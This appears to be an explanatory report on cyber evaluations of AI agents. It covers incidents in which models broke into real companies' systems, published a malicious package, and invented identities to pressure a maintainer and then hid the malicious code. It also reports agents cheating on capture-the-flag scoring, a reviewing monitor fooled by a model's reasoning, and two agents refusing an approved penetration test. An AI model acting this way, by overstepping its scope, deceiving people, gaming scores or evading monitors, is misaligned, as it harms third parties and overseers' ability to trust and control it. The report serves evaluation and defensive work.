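The signs of a test are hard to hide. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Models also don't always mention that they think they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness, some of which never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

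"Belief" is a loose word for what a model has concluded about its target. Evaluators can see what the model writes in its reasoning, how it answers questions and what it does, and these may conflict.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the attack in August and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to METR.

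OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced the six break-ins, in three incidents, that it had found among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a path to the internet open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. The prompts described the environment as an offline simulation and set no limits on where to look for the flag.

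Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it encounters a real system, because Anthropic did not report how many of the other runs encountered one.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic saw a possible pattern of newer models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different tasks, targets and clues.

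The caution was justified, because Anthropic published a longer assessment in September whose results for each model complicate the July account. The assessment was based partly on resampling, in which researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen point, edit what the model has seen, restart it from there and check whether it acts differently.

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It called the site real in its reasoning, then downloaded user records and deleted an account. In three other runs of the same evaluation, the model attacked the same company and did not stop on recognising that it was real.

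When the researchers paused the run and questioned the model, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization. Its most common assumption was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorization, the model answered every time that it had none.

The replays fit these answers. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut it to 23%, most of it read-only browsing, and a message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real but had taken the exercise as permission.

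Mythos 5 carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

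The researchers showed each piece of output from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the run's history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for only 1%. Evidently, the model could recognize output from real systems when it saw each piece in isolation, but not while it was carrying out the task.

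Stronger hints that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to the attack, adding evidence of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

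The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the task. The model then tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. Some time later, it recognised a company's name and stopped.

The model's decision to stop looked in July like the best behavior of the three, but it seems to have been lucky. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, so the evidence that the target was real did affect its behavior.

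Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. This brings the total to four incidents across seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

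Anthropic's explanation changed as the evidence changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By the end of August, it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, it added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

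### AISI's incident

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in the test that led to its incident of 25–28 July, so that they could download tools, and it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

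Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of 43 (21%). The gap is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. A single run that went wrong could have caused later runs to go wrong too.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they don't explain why the other 112 runs, which also had them, had no such attacks.

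Errors in some of the prompts may better explain the misbehaviour. They led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

AISI's uncertainty about what the agents believed is hard to resolve because the agents' conduct is ambiguous. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It may have known it was deceiving a real person, but an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the game would have had the same reason to hide what it had done.

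Both organisations asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI was still settling the scope of its review when it published its report. METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident.

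### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI next built a test in which similar conduct could do no damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with its cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra in 29.2%.

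AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply instructed it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but the reply neither gave nor refused permission, so these results don't show what Astra would have done after a clear refusal.

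AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. The models may have noticed that the environment was artificial and acted differently. If models are more likely to attack when they spot a simulation, Astra's higher attack rate could reflect better detection as well as greater willingness to attack.

OpenAI's own test of attacks on the surrounding infrastructure gave the opposite ranking of Astra and Sol. Sol often attempted such an attack, and Astra never did. The tests differ in too many ways to tell which ranking is right, and a developer that had run only one of them would have been confident in its ranking without good reason. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

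### Lost caution or persistence

Two explanations fit most of these events. The framing explanation is that a model stops being cautious when a task is called an exercise, because nothing in an exercise can be harmed and everything in it may be attacked. The persistence explanation is that the framing is incidental, and a model that has worked for hours on a hard task keeps looking for a way through and uses whatever it finds.

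The incidents alone aren't enough to separate the two, because in each one a model was told to play a game and struggled to finish it. Anthropic's replays are more useful because Anthropic changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the replayed run | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that the target was real | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 | Little or no change in actions |
| An explicit statement that the target was real | Mythos 5, research model | Both stopped, though Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a simulated route |
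| A notice forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Action against the target fell from 69% to 23% |
| A reminder of the scope just before the next action | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | Research model | Gave up in every replay from the point where its target went down |

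The results for Opus 4.7 support a version of the framing explanation in which the model treats the exercise as permission to proceed, and its belief about whether the target is simulated matters less. Opus 4.7 resembles in this the models in Jones and colleagues' benchmark that judged a site to be real and carried on.

The last two rows support the persistence explanation. The research model was still playing a capture-the-flag game when it received permission to quit, and it quit. A few turns of Mythos 5's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of a clear instruction.

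The two causes also seem to reinforce each other. The researchers asked Mythos 5 at different points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it published, almost none did, although it had seen more evidence. If persistence produced the stated belief in a simulation, that belief was not an independent cause of the attack.

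One weakness of replays is that each starts with a record of the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may simply continue. Anthropic therefore also ran fresh simulations of a capture-the-flag task whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described some part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

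Harm occurred only in runs where the model called the situation fake, so the harm rate can be split in the same way as a cyber score. It equals the share of runs in which the model makes that claim, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it then does serious harm. Both shares were lower for the newer models, which fits the framing explanation. However, the models were right that the situation was fake, because the environment was simulated. An automated auditor was also trying to draw out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

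Other simulations again suggest that persistence is a cause. In software and data engineering tasks that were impossible to complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. These tasks were not capture-the-flag games, so models can behave this way without exercise framing.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended.

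Training may explain both tendencies. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. Some of these environments also contained broken tasks, on which Mythos 5 occasionally justified reckless actions by pointing out that the website was fake. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly over concerns that they made models lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

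An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly by giving models four versions of one simulated task. Two would present the work as an exercise and two as an ordinary job, and one of each pair would have no solution within its scope. All four would carry the same scope statement. The explanations predict different rates of out-of-scope attacks:

| Version | If framing is the cause | If persistence is the cause | If it takes both |
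|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, solvable | High | Low | Low |
| Exercise, blocked | High | High | High |
| Ordinary job, solvable | Low | Low | Low |
| Ordinary job, blocked | Low | High | Low |

Mythos 5's high rate on Anthropic's sandbox tasks, which resemble the bottom row, suggests that framing isn't the only cause. Persistence on blocked tasks doesn't seem to be the only cause either, since misbehavior also occurred in some of AISI's runs with a working solution, which resemble the top row. Either factor is probably enough for some models, and the combination is probably worse. However, these tests used different tasks, and nobody appears to have run all four versions of the same task.

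### Checks before, during and after a run

Evaluators can address the framing by stating the scope and giving the model accurate facts about the environment, and they can address persistence by setting a solvable task and giving the model a working way to exit.

The scope statement should list the systems the model may touch and rule out everything else, including people and public services. Anthropic thinks a clear one might have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Even a clear statement is only a partial defence, as Astra's later runs and the violations in ScopeBench show. A reminder worked best on Mythos 5 when it was recent, so the software that runs the test could repeat the limits at intervals. In a comparison of framings, every version needs the same reminders.

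The description should also include only claims that the evaluator has checked. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, which gave the model a reason to interpret every sign of a real network as part of the simulation.

Evaluators have to check isolation by trying to reach outside systems from every machine the model might come to control. The research model reached the internet through its targets, which had access that its starting point lacked. Evaluators also need to check invented company names against real ones. Mathur reports that even on AISI's offline Zero Energy range, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. Because the models had no way out, the error affected only how the score should be interpreted.

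It also helps to confirm that the target will stay available for as long as a run may last, that the intended solution works and that the model can end the task. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some were longer than the 24 hours that the research model's target was available.

Evaluators have to monitor a run while it is in progress. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the conduct had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring that happened to pick up unusual traffic. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

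The monitor also has to suit the test. Anthropic ran several of its existing safeguards on the records of its first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers for released models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Claude Code's check on risky actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
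| Review after the run by another model | Caught it | Missed it | Caught it |

The misuse classifiers seem to have done best, but they reacted to the instructions alone, before the model had done anything. They would have stopped a properly contained evaluation just as quickly, so they can't distinguish an authorized attack from an unauthorized one. Claude Code's check did badly on the research model, possibly because the run closely resembled an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

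The after-the-run review missed Mythos 5's behavior for a different reason. The model repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the review accepted the claim. The review flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. At least one monitor should therefore see only the model's actions. An alarm on any connection to an address outside the range is an even simpler safeguard, and it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

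After the run, the evaluator can use the transcript to work out what the model took the target to be. Three questions cover most of it:

- Did the model treat the target as simulated, as real, or as uncertain?
- Did it think that it had permission, and from whom?
- When did its view change, and what had it just seen or done?

The question about permission has to be separate from the question of whether the target is real. Opus 4.7 would have passed a check that covered only whether it recognized that the company was real.

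To learn whether the model believed its target was real, an evaluator can start with its written reasoning. The evaluator can also pause a copy of the run and ask the model, but the answers depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the answer as private. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when the researchers asked why it was proceeding. Showing the evidence to a fresh copy of the model, as Anthropic did, avoids some of these problems because that copy didn't take the actions it is being asked about.

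These answers belong beside the score, since a model that captures the flag by way of someone else's server may get full marks.

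## What success in an exercise shows about attacks on real systems

Suppose a model agrees to break into the bakery website, makes a full effort, stays within its scope and gets the flag. It has shown that it can exploit a missing check on order numbers after being told that the site has a weakness. How well it would do against a real bakery depends on how the exercise differs from a real attack, since some differences make the exercise easier and others make it harder.

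### How an exercise differs from an attack

| | Typical exercise | Real attack | Which is easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | The organiser has made sure that one exists | There may be no way in | Exercise |
| Goal | A flag confirms success | The attacker has to judge what is worth taking and whether it worked | Exercise |
| Defenders | None | Staff and software may shut the attacker out | Exercise |
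| Clutter | A few machines, most of them relevant | Possibly thousands of machines, most of them irrelevant | Exercise |
| Being noticed | Costs nothing | May end the attack or lead to an arrest | Exercise |
| Choice of target | Fixed | The attacker can move on to someone weaker | Real attack |
| Methods | Usually technical only | The attacker can also deceive staff or buy stolen passwords | Real attack |
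| Budget | Set by the evaluator | Whatever the attacker will spend | Depends on the attacker |

Knowing that an exercise has a solution helps a model even if it gets no other hint. A player who has found nothing after three hours knows there is a way in and keeps looking, but someone attacking a real system can't tell whether a way in exists. The flag also helps a model check whether it has succeeded. A model that wrongly thinks it has will find that it has no flag to submit, and it can go back to work.

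Real attackers also have advantages. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) notes that most breaches involve methods such as reusing stolen credentials, deceiving users and exploiting unpatched flaws. Many criminals also don't care which company they attack. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into any one company would have a 92% chance of at least one success across 50 companies, if the attempts were independent. For these reasons, evaluators can't convert an exercise score into a real success rate by applying a fixed discount.

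### Flags captured without breaking in

The script that scores a capture-the-flag puzzle checks only the submitted string, not how the model got it. If a past player has published a solution to the bakery puzzle, a model can find the page, copy "flag{sourdough}" and get the same point as a model that found the flaw. It can also get the point by reading the flag from a file that the organiser left on the model's machine by mistake.

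In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often this happens. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles and tools that included web search. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs in total. One prompt didn't mention cheating, one prohibited it, and the third listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure.

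The researchers audited every run in four stages. A judge model read the transcript, a program searched it for suspicious commands, the judge reconsidered any disagreements, and a person resolved those that remained. The researchers then dropped 23 runs in which one model, Grok 4.20, had mostly stopped without doing anything. The table shows the results for the remaining runs. The second and third pass rates were calculated from the published counts.

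| | No instruction | Prohibition | Prohibition with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Pass rate without cheated passes | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no puzzles. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two without cheating, which the researchers say inflated its score fivefold.

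That description probably exaggerates the effect on estimates of ability. A cheated run, like a refused one, doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle without cheating. When the prompt prohibited cheating, GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles without it, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20, up from eight. Among the 21 models with valid runs under both prompts, the prohibition cut cheated passes from 75 to 30 but left the overall pass rate at about 42%. Models seem to have cheated on many puzzles they could have solved without cheating, so the 26.1% understates their ability.

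The definition of cheating was also broad, since a run could count as cheated if the model searched for the competition by name, even if it found no solution. This helps explain why an earlier audit, which looked for confirmed cheating, found it in only 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. The first prompt also included no instruction against searching. Looking things up is a normal part of hacking, but the web has many answers to old puzzles and seldom has a guide to breaking into a particular company.

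Prohibiting cheating reduced it but did not stop it. Even under the threat of failure, eight models had at least one cheated pass. Cases of cheating by web search fell from 161, when there was no instruction against it, to 25, while cases of searching the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. The figures for single models are less certain, because each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt. Even when no cheating occurred, the result for a puzzle changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from a difference of four puzzles or fewer.

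Evaluators can prevent most of this by cutting off the internet, keeping answers off the model's machine and using unpublished puzzles. Generating a new flag for each run also makes a published flag useless, although a model could still follow the published method. Where these controls are missing, someone has to read the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the safety documents and technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four had evaluated cyber skills, and none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating.

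### From puzzles to a hardened network

AISI has made its tests more realistic in stages, from expert-level puzzles to "The Last Ones" and then to Zero Energy, whose results it published in December 2026.

| | Expert puzzles | "The Last Ones" | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Separate puzzles | Small, weakly defended company network | Small company network with stronger controls |
| Planted solution | Yes | Yes | No |
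| Defences | Vary by puzzle | No defenders or defensive software | Automated protection on machines, no security team |
| Result | Mythos Preview solved 73% | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

Based on results from the range "The Last Ones", AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. The range had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

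Mythos Preview never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, says a newer version of the model later finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

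AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Administrators on the simulated network had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software monitored individual machines for malicious activity. The models started without login credentials and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

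AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, describes models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

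The report's most important caveat for a complete attack concerns the starting position. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network but gives little evidence of whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

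Other omissions made the work inside the network easier. No security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because the set worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The developers' cyber safeguards were also off, although that affects who could use the model's skill more than whether the model has it.

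The network also differed from most real ones in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. It had none of the old, half-forgotten systems common in real networks, and those systems can waste an attacker's time or provide an easy way in.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

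Haigh's two judgements are compatible, because a model that can't reliably beat the best-defended organisations may still beat many ordinary ones. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is poor evidence that it would fail against a typical company.

### A live network, with permission

Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on a real university computer science network with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten security professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses, starting with the access of an ordinary student. The task description was a form of real-target framing, but the network's owner had actually agreed to the test.

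The researchers took precautions that a sealed exercise doesn't need. A team member watched every agent and could stop it at any time, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. Participants had to avoid destructive actions and stay within the listed sections, and none of the agents left those sections.

There was no flag, so the researchers had to decide what a finding was worth. They gave each participant a total score, S, by adding up the technical complexity, C, and the severity, W, of every valid finding:

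S = sum of (C + W)

W ran from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. C depended on how difficult the flaw was to find, D, and to exploit, E. It was D + E if the participant exploited the flaw and D − 0.2E if they only confirmed that it existed. For example, a participant would earn 18 points (8 + 10) for exploiting a critical flaw rated 5 for both kinds of difficulty, and 12 points (8 + 4) for only confirming it.

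The researchers also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and keeps notes so that the agent can run for many hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined several models. The table compares the agents' scores on the live network with their Cybench scores, where the paper gives them.

| Participant | Cybench | Valid findings | Live-network score |
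|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | – | 82% | 95.2 |
| Median professional | – | – | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | – | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | – | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 80% | 19.4 |
| Claude Code and MAPTA | – | Refused | 0 |
| Incalmo | – | None | 0 |

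ARTEMIS with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The order depends partly on how the researchers weighted complexity against severity. If they had scored severity alone, the overall winner would have come fourth and ARTEMIS would still have come second.

Three of the agents scored zero. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, even though the university had approved it, and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network. ARTEMIS never refused, though it used some of the same models as the two agents that did. The researchers attribute this difference to the software and prompts around the models.

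Cybench scores barely predicted how differently two agents would perform on a live network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored within three percentage points of each other on the Cybench puzzles, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. Each agent had only one live run, so the exact ratio is unreliable. A plausible reason for the gap is that CyAgent ended its run after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working for 16, of which the researchers counted the first ten. Short puzzles on a single machine don't reward an agent for planning or for persisting through a large network.

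A flag normally lets a model confirm that its attack worked. ARTEMIS, working on a live network without flags, once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. In a puzzle, the missing flag would have exposed the error, but here someone had to check the claim. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings.

A follow-up test measured how much ARTEMIS gained from knowing what to look for. The researchers chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave it hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once. According to the paper's results table, which disagrees with the text about one flaw, ARTEMIS found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one when given only the machine's address. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS was limited more by its ability to spot weaknesses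 than by its ability to exploit them. A capture-the-flag description provides some of the same help, so a capture-the-flag score may overstate how well a model finds flaws on its own.

The messiness of real systems sometimes helped the agent, ARTEMIS. It broke into an old server that none of the ten professionals did, because their browsers refused to load the server's outdated page and they gave up. But ARTEMIS struggled to use a graphical web page through which eight of the professionals found a serious flaw.

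The study still left out two important parts of a real attack. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study didn't test whether the agents could avoid detection. Participants also had only ten hours of active work, while most professional tests last one to two weeks. The models date from 2025, so the rankings are out of date, and the study's most lasting result is the mismatch between puzzle scores and live scores.

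More recent work on real software suggests that newer models depend less on planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working exploit for it. AISI used several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration errors, and fixed several real problems they found. Nobody had planted these flaws for a test, but neither case involved an opponent trying to stop the models.

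### Finding the bottleneck in an attack

Even a realistic test measures only part of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to work out which parts matter. They start from the attack chain, a standard description of an intrusion in seven stages, from surveying the target to stealing or damaging something. They argue that the main danger of AI is that it could greatly reduce the resources attackers need for the most demanding stages.

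A hypothetical attack shows why it matters which stage an exercise tests. Suppose the attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 10 to survey the target, 60 to find and exploit a flaw, and 30 to stay hidden. A model that makes exploitation ten times faster cuts those 60 hours to 6 and the whole attack to 46. The tenfold gain on the tested skill makes the whole attack only about twice as fast. Further gains in exploitation could save at most another six hours, and staying hidden now takes most of the remaining time.

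To find the bottlenecks in practice, the researchers looked at over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack. They combined data from past breaches with experts' estimates of what each stage cost. They then picked 50 unpublished challenges that tested the most important stages.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of the 50 tasks. Its success rate was 40% on tasks that involved avoiding detection or attribution and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Those rates are out of date, but they show that a single average can hide large differences between skills. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that evaluations often neglected evasion and the ability to keep access to a system. Zero Energy only partly fills that gap, because it had automated protection but nobody investigating alerts.

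The framework is weakest at the step from a test result to a cost. The 50 challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, so even a high score on the right stage would be subject to the limits of that format. A solve rate also doesn't measure time or money saved. AISI's figure of $168 per run is closer to the measure required, but calculating a saving would also require knowing what a skilled person would charge for the same job.

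### Whether attackers would use the skill

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that even a perfect measure of skill would leave out most of what determines risk. Assessing risk requires identifying a harm, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad it will be. A benchmark covers the first step and part of the second.

How often attackers use a skill depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise, and helps them get past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

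Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models write convincing emails and many people had expected a surge after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Another monitoring group saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails was probably not what limited attackers, though they allow that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the models.

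They also applied their method to the chat assistants they had tested, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of 100 realistic requests for technical help and answered 33% to 55% of them correctly. Despite the high compliance rates, the researchers rated the risk as moderate because the assistants helped attackers do familiar things somewhat faster but didn't let a complete beginner carry out a whole attack.

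Both examples are now old, and the second conclusion holds up less well today than the method used to reach it. Asking the same questions about Zero Energy gives a mixed answer. The $168 cost and the ability to run many copies at once would appeal to attackers. The models also worked without human help, so an attacker might need little expertise. But anyone using the public versions would have to get past safeguards that AISI had switched off, and the test didn't show whether the models could evade a security team.

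The models worked alone in the test, so it also didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. AISI commissioned research on that question, though with earlier models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which 157 people attempted security challenges. The trial was designed to show how access to AI changes what less skilled attackers can do.

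Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which skills will become dangerous. If so, evaluators should test widely, because a rising score may be the first warning of a threat that had seemed unlikely. They accept that their framework is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. The rapid progress on AISI's ranges supports the objection, because a programme that tested only the skills attackers were already using might have noticed it much later.

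### The case for permissive tests

Evaluators answer the complaint that their tests are unrealistic by saying that the tests are meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI says it uses "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. If a model fails when there are no defenders or filters, it should also fail against the same target when both are in place.

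That reasoning holds only if the test brings out the model's full ability. A model that fails with a small budget or poor tools might succeed with more money or better tools. The conditions in AISI's Zero Energy tests were generous in some ways and limited in others. AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities and expects that better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

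Success under permissive conditions is easier to interpret. It shows that the model has the skill, though other barriers might still stop an attacker. AISI, quoted by Mathur, lists these barriers as the safeguards and monitoring around the model, the need to get into the network, and the need to avoid or outpace its defenders.

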